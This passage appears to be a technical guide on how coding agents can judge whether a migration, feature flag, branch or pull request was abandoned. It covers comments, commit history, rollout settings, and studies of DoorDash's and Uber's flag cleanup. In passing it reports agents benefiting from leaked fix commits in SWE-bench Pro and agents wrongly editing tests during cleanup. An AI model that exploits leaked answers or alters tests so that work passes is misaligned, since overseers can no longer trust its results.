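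Agents may not trace calls unprompted. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) examined agents that had a tool for exploring a program's structure. The agents used it mainly to read source code. Questions about callers, callees or the effects of a change made up 0.56% to 1.60% of queries in one harness and 3.24% to 7.15% in another. The agents may have traced some calls with ordinary text searches, so these figures don't show how often they traced calls overall.

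Developers also waste effort on unused code. *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment* (2023) cites a case study of a company's web application in which 48% of the changes to dead methods were unnecessary, for example because somebody later deleted the method. An agent that improves an abandoned migration wastes effort in a similar way.

Code with no visible callers may still be needed. A framework may find a handler by its name at run time, and a public library's callers are in other people's repositories. A developer can check by recording which files a running application uses over a period, but this can miss a job that runs only at the end of the tax year. New code in an ongoing migration may also have no callers yet, because its author plans to connect it last.

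Skipped tests can add some detail. In a Python project, the agent can run `pytest -rs` to see the reason for each skip and `git log -S'skip' -- tests/orders/` to find the commits that added or removed skips. A skip added the week the Result work stopped, with a note such as "until the payments API returns order IDs", suggests that the work was paused. The agent can then check whether the API now returns those IDs.

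A passing test is weaker evidence that code is in use than it seems, because test suites often exercise every function they can import, including ones that no customer reaches. It is also a mistake to treat a skipped test as a fault to repair. An agent that re-enables the test and then changes the Result code until the test passes has resumed the migration without deciding to.

### Reading comments

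A comment such as `TODO: convert remaining handlers to Result` records what somebody intended when they wrote it, though it is phrased as an instruction. They may since have done the work or changed their mind.

*Automating the Removal of Obsolete TODO Comments* (2021) describes a comment in ClusterFuzz, a Google project, that told developers to "remove include_strategies once refactor is complete". The developers finished the refactor and removed include_strategies, but the comment stayed for more than a year. An agent that believed the comment would have looked for an unfinished refactor when the work was already done.

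Researchers use the term "self-admitted technical debt" for comments in which developers acknowledge a shortcut or missing work. Such comments vary greatly in how long they last. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (2026) followed them through nine scientific projects and found that developers removed 37.8% on average, with a range from 15.0% to 58.6%. It also summarises earlier studies of other open-source software. Bavota and Russo found that developers removed about 57% of the comments across 159 projects, and Maldonado and colleagues found that they removed 40.5% to 90.6% across five.

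The time to removal varied just as much. The median ranged from 18 to 173 days in Maldonado's five projects and from 112 to 497 days in the scientific projects. *Evidence is All We Need* (2024) found a median under 10 days in about a tenth of the projects it studied and over 100 days in 40% of them. These medians leave out comments that are still in the code.

A 14-month-old TODO can be old for one project and ordinary for another, so an agent could compare its age with that of other TODOs in the same repository. It could also run `git log -1 --author='<name>'` to check whether the TODO's author still contributes. According to *Is Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tested?* (2026), Maldonado and colleagues found that the developer who introduced the debt often resolved it. If that person left a year ago, anyone else is probably less likely to return to the work.

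The position of a comment may matter too. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) covers 477 repositories, 159 of them for software built around large language models. In those 159, developers removed 49.1% of all debt comments but only 4.2% of the first debt comments in each file. They tended to clean up recent, local problems and leave the older ones. A TODO near the foundation of a module can therefore survive for years without anyone planning to act on it.

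Many comments are also too vague to interpret. Selvanayagam and colleagues checked 377 comments that their software had labelled as admitted debt and found that 166 weren't. Of the 211 real ones, they set aside 68 because the comment gave no clear task or too little context. An agent that searches for "TODO" will find a similar mixture, and it shouldn't invent a plan when a comment is unclear.

### Finding the reason in commits and issues

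Commit messages often help more than comments because each has a date and an author and describes a specific change. But many don't explain why the author made the change. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for richer commit messages, criticises the common short format, in which a message might read "refactor: clean up utils". In the orders module, that message wouldn't show whether its author was preparing the next conversion or tidying up after the last one.

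The agent should use `git show` to read the full messages of the commits that started, reversed or last advanced the migration, and look for an issue number. On GitHub, a command such as `gh issue view 482 --comments` retrieves the discussion. If the person in charge commented "we're staying with exceptions", that outweighs every other cue, unless a later comment reverses it. An issue closed as "not planned" is good evidence if a person closed it. Some projects use a tool that closes any issue after a period of silence, and such a closure adds nothing to what the agent already knew from the dates.

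Often the linked history will contain nothing related to a comment. In the nine scientific projects, 52.4% of the comments admitting technical debt had no related admission in a linked commit, pull request or issue. Another 40.9% led only to a commit, and 0.4% led all the way to an issue. Of the admissions that began in an issue, 78.7% stayed there, so the agent should also search the issue tracker directly for terms such as "Result" and `use_result_api`. Finding nothing there either is little evidence of whether the work was dropped.

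### Combining the cues

A cue's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the cue if the migration was abandoned, divided by the probability of seeing it if the migration was only paused. The further the ratio is above 1, the more strongly the cue favours abandonment. A ratio below 1 favours a pause, and a ratio of 1 favours neither.

The orders module gives two main cues. The first is newer handlers written in the old style, assumed here to appear in 60% of abandoned migrations and 10% of paused ones, a ratio of 6. The second is 14 months of silence, assumed to occur in 70% of abandoned migrations and 20% of paused ones, a ratio of 3.5. These figures are invented, and no known study has measured the real ones.

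If the two explanations start out equally likely, the odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying by each ratio updates them:

1 × 6 × 3.5 = 21

The odds are now 21 to 1 that the migration was abandoned, which is a probability of 21 / (21 + 1), or about 95%.

This multiplication is valid only if the cues are independent once we know whether the developers abandoned the work, and they may not be. For example, the only person who understands the Result style may have spent the past 14 months on another project. Even if she planned to return, her absence would explain both why her colleagues kept writing handlers the old way and why nobody extended Result.

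In that case, the silence adds little evidence once the agent has seen the newer handlers. If its ratio falls to 1.5, the odds of abandonment are 6 × 1.5 = 9 to 1, or a 90% probability. The chance of a pause rises from about 5% to 10%, which matters if the agent is considering deletion.

The estimate also depends on the starting odds. On a team that nearly always finishes its migrations, the agent might start at odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance of abandonment. The same cues would then raise that chance to 84% if they were independent and 69% if they shared a cause.

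A comment on the issue can outweigh both cues. Suppose the agent finds one from last month saying the Result work will resume after the holiday season, and that such a comment is 20 times as likely if the work is paused as if it is abandoned. Odds of abandonment of 21 to 1 would drop to about even, and odds of 9 to 1 would drop to a probability of about 31%. So it is worth checking the issue even when the code and history seem clear.

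Teams that want better figures could review their past migrations, record which ones they finished, and count how often each cue appeared. A dozen cases won't give precise ratios, but they may show that some supposed warning signs are common in migrations the team later completed. Without such data, an agent should report the cues rather than a figure like 95%, which looks more exact than the assumptions behind it.

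### Whether agents read the history by default

Agents differ in how often they use Git without being told to. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 runs on coding tasks. In a comparison of several models and settings, the commands `git status`, `git diff` and `git show` made up 0.7% to 11.4% of actions. Claude Opus 4.8, run in Claude Code at its lowest reasoning effort, had the lowest share, and GPT-5.6 Sol, run in a simpler harness, had the highest.

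Much of this was probably agents checking their own edits. The share of runs with such a check after the last counted edit rose from 12.7% at Opus's lowest tested reasoning effort to 66.8% at its highest. The category also excludes `git log` and `git blame`, so it is only a rough measure of how much agents investigate the code's history.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, found that the public version of SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 coding tasks, accidentally included commits from after each task's starting point, so an agent exploring the history could find the correct fix. When the researchers removed those commits, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 57.5% to 50.6%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each lost between three and four points. The other ten models' success rates changed by about a point or less, which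 suggests that most of them seldom found or used the later commits.

Instructions can change this habit. The researchers told four Qwen models to run `git log -p` and `git blame` on every file before editing it, and to search the history for each symbol named in the task. The success rate of Qwen3.6 27B rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. But the history still included the later commits, and the researchers attribute much of the gain to those commits. They didn't test the instructions with the later commits removed, so the result doesn't show how much ordinary history would help.

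Researchers worried about such leaks have restricted Git in both testing and training. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) forbids `git log` and `git show`, and where it can't disable them, it counts a successful run as a failure if the agent used either one. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a model trained with those commands blocked. Its performance fell slightly when the researchers later allowed them. They attribute this to its inexperience with the commands. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) replaces each project's history with one commit, as Yuan and colleagues' cleanup benchmark does, but acknowledges that a developer investigating the same fault would reasonably consult the log.

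These restrictions make benchmark scores fairer, but they may also leave some models with little practice at checking commit history, which matters for abandoned work, so even an agent with a high score may not do it.

### How much the history helps

Agents can investigate commit history well when a task clearly calls for it. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 79 bug fixes in Java projects and asked which commit had introduced each bug. It ran every case three times and didn't tell the agent how to search.

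In 79.7% of the 237 runs, the agent began by searching the log and then opened individual commits. Only 1.3% of its Git commands were `git blame`. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that were correct with the share of all correct answers it found, was 0.771 out of 1, higher than the scores of the ten specialised methods in the comparison. After the researchers corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous cases, the agent's score rose to 0.938. A run took about 50 seconds and cost 17 cents.

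The researchers then deleted all the commit messages. The agent needed a third more command-line calls, but its accuracy fell only to 0.751, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. It could work out most of what had happened from the changes themselves. Messages may matter more for finding out why a developer stopped, however, which is harder to verify than the origin of a bug.

Commit history has helped less, and less consistently, with repairing bugs. *HAFixAgent* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave agents information about the commits that last changed the faulty lines in 854 Java bugs and 501 Python bugs. With the best choice of historical information, the strongest model repaired 4.4% more Java bugs and 1.1% more Python bugs than it did without history. Weaker models gained up to 64.3%. The agents already knew where each bug was, so these figures don't include any benefit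 from using history to locate the faulty code.

Commit history may also help an agent locate the code it needs to change. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) reports that an agent did this more reliably when it could search recent commits and linked issues.

*Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a well-organised history helps agents repair faults. The researchers took large agent-written changes that had broken working tests and used another model to split each one into small commits with explanatory messages. They also ran an automated search for the commit that caused the failure and gave the result to the repairing agent. Four of six models repaired more faults, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse. The repair rates of the two most thoroughly tested models rose from 26.9% to 31.3% and from 30.8%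 to 36.0%.

Two of the cases show how much a repair can depend on commit messages. In one, an agent had added a function call that cleared some data too early. Without the commit history, the model repairing the code deleted the call and broke three other tests. When it had the history, it read why the call was there and moved it later, which fixed the fault without breaking anything else.

In the other case, a commit had removed line breaks that the program needed, and its message wrongly described them as redundant. The repairing model found the deleted code and repeatedly proposed restoring it, but kept returning to the message and wondering whether the tests were wrong. It ran out of steps without changing anything. The case shows that an agent should check a commit message against the code that the commit changed, though not how often developers' messages mislead, because another model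 had written this one.

Old records can mislead an agent even when they are accurate. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code records of its earlier tasks in the same repository. On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, one memory system raised its success rate from 35.3% to 40.4% when the records were relevant. This was a net gain, because the agent also failed some tasks that it could solve without the records, mainly by reusing a record without checking that it still applied.

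The same problem could arise in the orders module. A commit message from 16 months ago might read "first step in moving all handlers to Result", which would have been true at the time. An agent that finds this message first should check the two later handlers before treating it as the current plan.

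## Telling from a feature flag whether work was shipped or dropped

Commit history shows what developers wrote, but not whether any customer has used it. When a feature flag controls the new code, an agent can often check for use by looking up the flag's current setting in the service that stores it. The setting shows which code path runs in production, and a cleanup must keep that path to preserve the program's current behavior. The setting reveals less about the developers' plans, because abandoned and postponed features may both be switched off.

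### From creation to removal

A feature flag exists in two places, a management system and the app's source code. *Introducing Piranha* (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020) describes how developers at Uber create one. They register the flag in the management system with its name, type, target rollout percentage, and the platforms and regions it covers, then write a check for it into the code. When the app starts, it fetches the flag's value over the network, and the value determines which path runs. Uber calls the new behaviour the treatment and the old behaviour the control.

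The gradual rollout ends when the treatment reaches everyone, or when the team gives up and returns everyone to the control. Either way, somebody should then disable the flag in the management system and delete its definition, its checks, the unused code path and that path's tests from the source.

Often nobody removes stale flags. Uber had more than 6,000 flags in 2020, and InfoQ's *How Uber Deals with Unreachable Code Associated to Feature Flags* (2020) lists three reasons Uber's engineers gave for the backlog: records didn't make clear whether a flag was stale, staff changes obscured who owned it, and there was little incentive to clean up. Teams also keep adding flags. One Atlassian engineer's service has had 160 flags since it began, 40 of them created in the past 60 days.

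An agent working in such a codebase will find old flags for both shipped and dropped work. Hagoel's *How We Used AI to Clean Up 200+ Feature Flags* (2026) reports that some features at the software company Relevance AI had been fully rolled out for months, while other flags were effectively dead.

### Why the source code isn't enough

In the invented orders module, the check in the cancellation handler might look like this:

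```
if flags.is_on("use_result_api", default=True):
    return cancel_order_result(order)
return cancel_order(order)
```

The default is the value the program uses when the flag service doesn't supply one. A developer chose it when writing the check, and nobody has to edit it when the rollout percentage changes. Here, a default of true may mean only that somebody once expected the Result style to win. The sample code that Chandratre and Datar give for DoorDash defaults to false, and it would look the same if the feature had reached every customer.

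Suppose an agent cleans up `use_result_api` after reading only the source code. It assumes the team chose the default, so it keeps `cancel_order_result` and deletes `cancel_order`. Once the team deploys that change, every cancellation runs through code that no customer has been using.

Tests may not catch an agent that keeps the wrong code path, because removing a flag normally includes deleting the tests for the discarded path. If the agent discards behaviour that customers depend on, it also deletes the tests for that behaviour, and the remaining tests cover the path it kept. The agent therefore needs to know the correct flag value before it edits anything.

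### What a rollout reading can mean

The table gives common explanations for each reading. They follow from how flags work, and no known study has measured how often each one applies.

| Production setting | Possible explanations | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| On for everyone | The feature shipped, or the flag is now an emergency switch | The flag's type and owner |
| Off for everyone | The feature never launched, failed its trial, is waiting for a fix, or is an emergency measure that is normally off | Earlier settings and any experiment result |
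| On for a percentage | A rollout is under way, or somebody stopped it partway | The date of the last change, then the owner |
| On for named customers or regions | The flag controls permissions or local rules | Whether the difference is permanent |
| No entry in the flag service | Somebody deleted the entry but left the code | Which value the program now falls back on |

The agent should confirm that the flag value it read came from production, because a flag can be fully on in a test environment and off for every customer.

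For the orders module, a flag at 0% rules out the possibility that the Result style reached customers and only the old code remains to be deleted. It does little to distinguish an abandoned migration from a paused one, since the flag would normally be at 0% in both cases. The likelihood ratio, the same measure used for the commit history, is therefore close to 1.

The flag's earlier settings may be more informative than its current one. If the flag went from 0% to 5% and back within a week, and the experiment record shows more failed checkouts, the team probably rejected the change. If the flag never rose above 0%, the team may have run out of time before the first trial.

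### How DoorDash determines the value

DoorDash built its cleanup system around this problem. The company's flags go through creation, experimentation, rollout, staleness and removal. A daily job uses the staleness test described earlier to find flags that are still in the code, haven't been modified for 90 days, and haven't been retired or added to an exclusion list. It then opens a Jira ticket and assigns it to the person who created the flag.

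*Automating Feature-Flag Cleanup at Scale with a Multi-Agent LLM System* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026), DoorDash's blog post about the project, describes stale flags as ones whose feature has fully shipped. But the system's test for stale flags doesn't check the rollout state, so an experiment left at 60% would also pass. The system therefore has to work out separately what happened to each flag.

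#### The live query

One agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, prepares each case. It reads the ticket and uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, to get the rollout percentage and winning version from the company's experimentation platform. It also searches the repository for references to the flag. It then writes a report proposing a target value, which is the flag value whose behavior the code should keep after the flag is removed.

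If a feature was abandoned, the platform shows a 0% rollout, so the agent proposes the baseline value and the later cleanup removes the feature. Querying the platform also helps with flags that hold a number, text or structured data, because knowing that the flag is "on" isn't enough to recover the exact value.

Chandratre and Datar found that the query added negligible delay and removed a recurring source of wrong values. They count it among the most valuable choices in the design, though they didn't test the system without it.

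#### The engineer's confirmation

An engineer checks every proposed value before any agent changes the code. This matters most for partial rollouts. If an experiment stopped after reaching 60% of customers, making either path permanent would change the product for some customers. The engineer can complete the rollout, reverse it, or skip the flag for now.

The confirmation also establishes that the feature isn't coming back, which the platform can't show. A 0% reading gives the agent a safe value to preserve, but the confirmation has to come from a person or from a record that a person left.

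DoorDash plans to skip this step for low-risk flags. Chandratre and Datar give the example of an on/off flag at 100% whose default in the code already matches production. Under that rule, abandoned features would still go to the engineer, since their flags aren't at 100%. The rule would need an exception for emergency switches, which can also meet both conditions.

#### Removal

After confirmation, a second agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, removes the flag. At DoorDash, the flag's name, the function that reads it and the code that acts on it are typically in three different files. The agent has to follow the calls between them, replace each call with the target value, and simplify any condition that can now have only one outcome. It then deletes the function that reads the flag and the flag's definition, and updates or deletes the affected tests.

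The agent then builds the program, runs the tests and a style checker, and measures patch coverage, the share of changed lines that the tests execute. Coverage must reach 95%. If a check fails, the agent tries to fix the cause and reruns the checks, within a one-hour limit. When all the checks pass, it opens a pull request assigned to the flag's owner.

Each agent works in its own Git worktree, a separate set of working files attached to the same repository. In early trials without worktrees, agents running at the same time edited the same files and corrupted one another's changes. Worktrees also let the team discard a failed cleanup without affecting anything else.

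### What DoorDash's results cover

Chandratre and Datar evaluated the 50 most recent removals as of April 14, 2026. Engineers accepted 31 of the pull requests unchanged and 14 after small revisions. The other five needed significant work by an engineer.

| Complexity | Flags | Accepted at once | Accepted after revision | Failed | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 min | $2.69 |
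| Medium | 18 | 14 | 3 | 1 | 10.4 min | $3.46 |
| Complex | 26 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 17.7 min | $6.20 |
| All | 50 | 31 | 14 | 5 | 13.8 min | $4.79 |

The most expensive runs took about 40 minutes and cost about $19. DoorDash estimates that a manual removal takes one to two hours, but it based this on its engineers' experience rather than timed work, so the saving is approximate.

All five failures happened because the flag's value passed through a long chain of functions across several files. The agent removed most of the unneeded code but missed one or two links, and an engineer could finish the job from there. The researchers saw no bugs or regressions in any of the 50 changes and concluded that the system's weakness is incomplete work.

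The paper describes the 14 revisions in two different ways, which complicates that conclusion a little. In one place, it attributes six to insufficient test coverage and eight to leftover code. In its breakdown by complexity, six still involve coverage, but six others involve incorrect changes to tests and only two involve leftover variables. The difference affects how closely a reviewer should read the test changes, because a wrongly edited test can hide a fault, which is more serious than an unused variable.

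The sample is also small, at 50 flags, and it wasn't random. The flags all came from one company's Kotlin repositories, and the system processed each flag only once. The researchers sorted the flags by complexity after seeing the work. Even if the sample had been random, a 95% confidence interval for the share of usable pull requests would run from about 79% to 96%, and finding no regressions in 50 changes would be consistent with a true regression rate of nearly 6%.

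The results don't separate flags at 0% from flags at 100%, which is the larger gap for abandoned features. The paper also doesn't report how often engineers corrected the proposed value. An engineer had confirmed the value of every flag in the sample before removal began, so the 90% figure measures how well agents carry out a decision, not whether they can make it alone.

### Uber's two systems

Uber automated part of the same job before language models could do it. Its tool, Piranha, takes a flag's name, its author and the behaviour to keep. It parses the source into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the code, and applies fixed rules. For example, if a condition is now always true, Piranha replaces the if statement with the code inside it. By March 2020, Uber had used the tool to remove about 2,000 flags.

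Piranha depends on Uber's flag management system to specify which behaviour to keep. Barik and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to tell when a flag was ready for removal. They think a flag should be at 100% treatment or 100% control before it is considered stale, because a partial rollout presumably means the experiment is still running. Even at 100%, developers may want to keep the flag.

In practice, the pipeline used a simpler rule and treated a flag as stale when nobody had modified it in the management system for a period chosen by each team, such as eight weeks. Every week, the pipeline generated changes for the stale flags and sent each change to the flag's author, who could accept it, edit it, or reject it and mark the flag as not stale. A separate bot reminded authors about changes they hadn't dealt with.

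A crude rule was usable as long as the author was still around to reject changes. Some authors had moved to other teams or left Uber, and many changes received no answer. InfoQ reports that engineers processed nearly 95% of the changes in Objective-C but only about 55% of those in Java, where Piranha's output needed more manual work. An unanswered request may therefore mean that the change was tedious to review, so it isn't good evidence that the flag was dead or that somebody wanted it.

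At DoorDash, an engineer confirms the flag's value before the edit, while Uber's Piranha gave engineers a finished change to review. Each change took under three minutes to generate, so rejecting it wasted little work. With a coding agent, asking before the edit seems safer, because a reviewer of a large change that passes its tests may concentrate on whether it is correct and forget to ask whether the team wanted it.

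Uber's newer system, AutoClean, adds AI agents to this process. Uber says it has processed more than 16,000 flags and removed more than a million lines of code, according to an October 2026 article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Uber с помощью ИИ удалила более миллиона строк кода* ("Uber used AI to delete more than a million lines of code").

AutoClean monitors the flag management system for cleanup candidates and gives an agent access to the code. Uber still uses PolyglotPiranha, a rule-based successor to Piranha that supports more languages, to simplify the conditions. If the tests then fail, AutoClean tries simple automatic repairs first. It passes harder decisions, such as whether to rewrite or delete a test, to other agents with limited powers.

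Uber doesn't accept passing tests as proof that a change is safe, since an agent might have deleted a test that was still needed or left the change unfinished. AutoClean runs further checks on the code, then runs AI reviewers, together called CodeCourt, that each check one requirement. A person makes the final decision to remove the flag.

These reviewers address the incomplete removals and wrongly edited tests that DoorDash also encountered. AutoClean's 16,000 flags show that the method works at a large scale, but the article doesn't report how often proposed removals were mistakes or explain how AutoClean distinguishes a dropped feature from a paused one.

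### Knight Capital and the cost of dormant code

The $460 million trading accident mentioned earlier happened at Knight Capital in 2012. The account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Knight settled the SEC's case without admitting or denying its findings.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. Part of that code counted the shares already traded and stopped sending orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter earlier in the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

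In July 2012, Knight deployed new code that reused Power Peg's old flag. The firm meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician missed one of eight servers. On August 1, orders carrying the flag reached that server and started Power Peg. It had no working counter, so it kept sending orders to the market. Power Peg handled 212 customer orders, which led to four million trades.

While looking for the cause, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse because Power Peg was still on those servers, and further orders activated it there too.

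Power Peg had once worked, but a change elsewhere in the program broke it while nobody was running it. The same could have happened to the Result code in the orders module, because developers have kept changing the module for 14 months without sending any customer requests through that code. An agent shouldn't assume the code is ready because it once passed review. It also shouldn't reuse the name `use_result_api` for a new switch, since a server still running the old version would interpret the flag the old way.

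### Flags that look stale but must stay

Some flags are still needed even though their value hasn't changed for years. A kill switch, for example, lets operators turn off a feature that is causing trouble without releasing a new version of the program. Barik and colleagues report that Uber keeps some flags at 100% so that it can turn off a minor feature whose crashes would otherwise take down the whole app. They add that most flags don't become kill switches, because most features are part of other features. Uber also keeps some flags for monitoring and debugging.

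An emergency switch can also be at 0%. Suppose the online shop has a flag called `pause_refunds`, which puts refunds in a queue when the payment provider is down. If the provider has never failed, the flag has always been off and the code behind it has never run in production. Its rollout history would look like that of a feature that never launched. If an agent deleted the flag, nothing would change until the provider's first outage, when staff would be unable to use it to queue refunds.

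Permission flags are easier to recognise, because their value usually depends on the customer. If subscribers get a feature and other customers don't, the split is probably intended. This may not be clear from an overall figure, such as 30% of customers having the feature, so the agent should check the flag's rules.

*Feature flag lifecycle management*, by FeatBit, which sells flag software, advises keeping flags that serve an active operation, permission, configuration or migration. It classes a flag separately, as "needs decision", if its rollout or experiment evidence is missing. `use_result_api` plainly belongs to a migration, but the hardest part is telling whether that migration is active, and the advice doesn't settle that.

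An agent can also check where else the flag's name appears. FeatBit's *AI-Powered Flag Cleanup* recommends searching services, tests, documents and dashboards before removing a flag. If `pause_refunds` appears in the instructions for handling a payment outage, the agent has good reason to leave the flag alone. A note or tag in the flag service may answer the question faster. A flag's absence from a list of exclusions is weaker evidence, because someone may have forgotten to add it.

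### Applying this to the orders module

The agent can first run `git grep -n use_result_api` to find direct uses of the flag's name. If the code reads the flag through another function, the agent should also search for that function's callers. In this example, the agent finds checks in four handlers, all defaulting to true.

Next, the agent should look up the flag in production and note its current setting, any rules for particular customers, the date of the last change and the earlier settings. The rollout is at 0%, so if no customers are exempt, the value that preserves current behaviour is false, the opposite of the default. If the agent can't access the flag service, it should ask someone for the setting rather than assume the default.

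Before proposing removal, the agent should check whether the flag might be an emergency switch. That is unlikely here, because during an outage operators would gain little from changing how a function reports errors. Abandonment is more likely than the 0% reading alone would suggest, because the two newer handlers raise exceptions and the work has made no progress for 14 months.

The agent can then give the developer a short report in the style of DoorDash's:

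> `use_result_api` is at 0% in production for all customers, but defaults to true in the code. If we remove it, I propose keeping the false path. That would delete the Result code and its tests from four handlers and leave the exception-raising code. I found no record of whether the Result migration will resume. Is the Result code safe to delete?

In its report, the agent separates the flag's value, which it looked up, from the decision to drop the migration, which it could only infer. A developer who still plans to finish the work can say so in one line before the agent deletes anything.

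If the developer confirms, the agent should first remove the checks and the Result code, wait until the new version is running on every server, and only then ask for the flag's entry to be deleted. Barik and colleagues warn that a fault in the flag service can make supposedly unreachable code run. With a default of true, losing contact with the service could send every customer to the Result code, and so could deleting the entry while the checks are still in the program.

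If the developer wants to keep the migration for later, the agent can propose changing the default to false. This means editing one value in each of the four handlers and leaving the Result code in place. During an outage, customers would then get the same behaviour they get now.

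## Judging unmerged branches, old plans and leftover task lists

Unfinished work also exists outside the main branch, in unmerged branches and pull requests and the plans and to-do lists that agents wrote for earlier tasks. An agent can easily mistake these for instructions. A branch called `result-everywhere` looks like the next step in a migration, and to-do items are phrased as commands.

### Work that has already reached the main branch

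GitHub's *Viewing branches in your repository* defines a stale branch as one with no commits in the last three months. According to *Managing our GitHub repositories' branches*, a guide for developers at London's Hackney Council, stale branches are usually unmerged features, short experiments or incomplete work. The label therefore doesn't show whether the work was abandoned or only paused.

A stale branch can also contain work that has already been merged. Many teams squash pull requests when they merge them. GitHub's *Pull request merges* explains that this combines all of a pull request's commits into one new commit on the base branch. The original commits stay on the old branch, and Git doesn't connect them to the new one. Atlassian's *Bitbucket Server/Data Center shows diff between branches even after they are merged* warns that comparing the two branches still shows differences. In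 a GitLab bug report, *Merged with squash commit does not add 'merged' label*, a squashed branch had no "merged" label and appeared to be two commits ahead of the main branch, although the main branch already contained its changes.

An agent should therefore look for the branch's pull request first:

```
gh pr list --state all --head result-everywhere
```

If the pull request was merged, the agent only needs to check for later commits on the branch. If there is no pull request, the agent can run `git cherry -v main result-everywhere` to compare the changes in the branch's commits with those in main. According to Git's documentation, the command puts a minus sign beside each commit that has an equivalent in main and a plus sign beside the others.

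The comparison works one commit at a time, so it usually misses a squash of several commits. The agent can get around this by creating a temporary commit that contains the branch's combined changes:

```
base=$(git merge-base main result-everywhere)
all=$(git commit-tree 'result-everywhere^{tree}' -p "$base" -m all)
git cherry main "$all"
```

A minus sign now means that main already has the whole change. A plus sign is less conclusive, because somebody may have edited the code while merging it.

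### Why pull requests stall

A pull request on GitHub is open, closed or merged. Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues (2021), in *On Wasted Contributions*, point out that GitHub has no status for abandonment, so "closed" covers both a maintainer's rejection and a contributor's disappearance. To find abandoned pull requests among 265,325 from outside contributors to ten large projects, they excluded merged ones and any that the contributor had updated in the past six months, then searched the discussions of the rest for terms such as "stale" and "no response".

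This left 4,450 pull requests. The researchers checked 100 by hand and found that contributors had abandoned 93 and maintainers had rejected the other seven. An agent could use the same method, but it would only learn that the contributor had stopped, not whether the project still wants the change.

The researchers also read 354 of the abandoned pull requests to find out what went wrong, and some had more than one problem. In 45.8%, the contributor had trouble addressing the maintainers' comments. Maintainers hadn't reviewed the work in 22.6%, automated checks had failed in 20.9%, and there were merge problems in 14.1%. Most contributors left without explaining why, so the researchers inferred these reasons. One contributor invited someone else to take over the work, which suggests the change was still worth making.

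In *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?*, Rahman, Akter and colleagues (2026) studied 14,234 pull requests that a bot had marked inactive in 19 projects. The bot normally adds this label after 60 days without activity and closes the pull request seven days later. The researchers read 1,500 general discussion threads and attributed 76.6% of the stalls to problems with communication or availability. The pull request's author had stopped responding in 15.4% of the threads, the reviewer had stopped responding in 14.9%, and 17.8% had little or no exchange.

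A reviewer explicitly rejected the change in only two of the 1,500 threads (0.13%). The share among all unmerged pull requests is probably higher, because many rejected ones close before a bot can label them. But when a bot has closed a pull request for inactivity, an agent shouldn't assume that anyone decided against the work.

### Pull requests opened by agents

Some leftover branches come from other agents. Several 2026 studies of agents' pull requests use the same public dataset, AIDev, so their samples may overlap and their results aren't independent.

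Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) looked at 8,106 bug fixes in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* Of these, 65.0% had been merged, 26.1% had been closed without merging, and 8.9% were still open. The researchers then examined 326 of the closed fixes to find out why they weren't merged. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) did the same for 306 fixes in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*.

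Two other studies included all kinds of changes. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared 545 closed pull requests from agents with 109 from humans. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 pull requests from agents.

| Study | Inactive or not reviewed | Replaced by other work | No reason found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
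| Alam and colleagues | 13.8% | 22.1% | 4.0% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 17.3% | 5.9% | 49.3% |
| Nakashima and colleagues, agents only | 7.5% | 9.2% | 69.0% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 38% | 23% | No separate figure |

Differences in how the studies define these categories and search for replacements may explain some of the variation. Alam and colleagues checked whether another merged pull request had resolved the linked issues. For the four agents that both bug-fix studies cover, they found a replacement in 64 of 235 cases (27%), compared with the 5.9% that Abujadallah and colleagues found. An agent that reads only the discussion may therefore miss a replacement that the linked issue would reveal.

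A closed pull request doesn't necessarily contain bad code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests and found clear evidence of a fault in the agent's work in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason.

Inactivity on a pull request that an agent opened is weak evidence of what the developer wants. Devin, a coding agent, can automatically close its own pull requests after seven days of inactivity. Nakashima and colleagues attributed 32.1% of Devin's closed pull requests to inactivity, compared with 2.8% of those opened by humans. In 7.5% of the cases that Abujadallah and colleagues read, the agent had failed, for example because its session had died.

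An agent may also stop after receiving feedback. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) call this "ghosting" and define it as a rejected pull request with no new commit for more than 14 days after human feedback. They found it in 3.8% of 2,364 pull requests that had received such feedback. The person who started the agent might still want the abandoned work.

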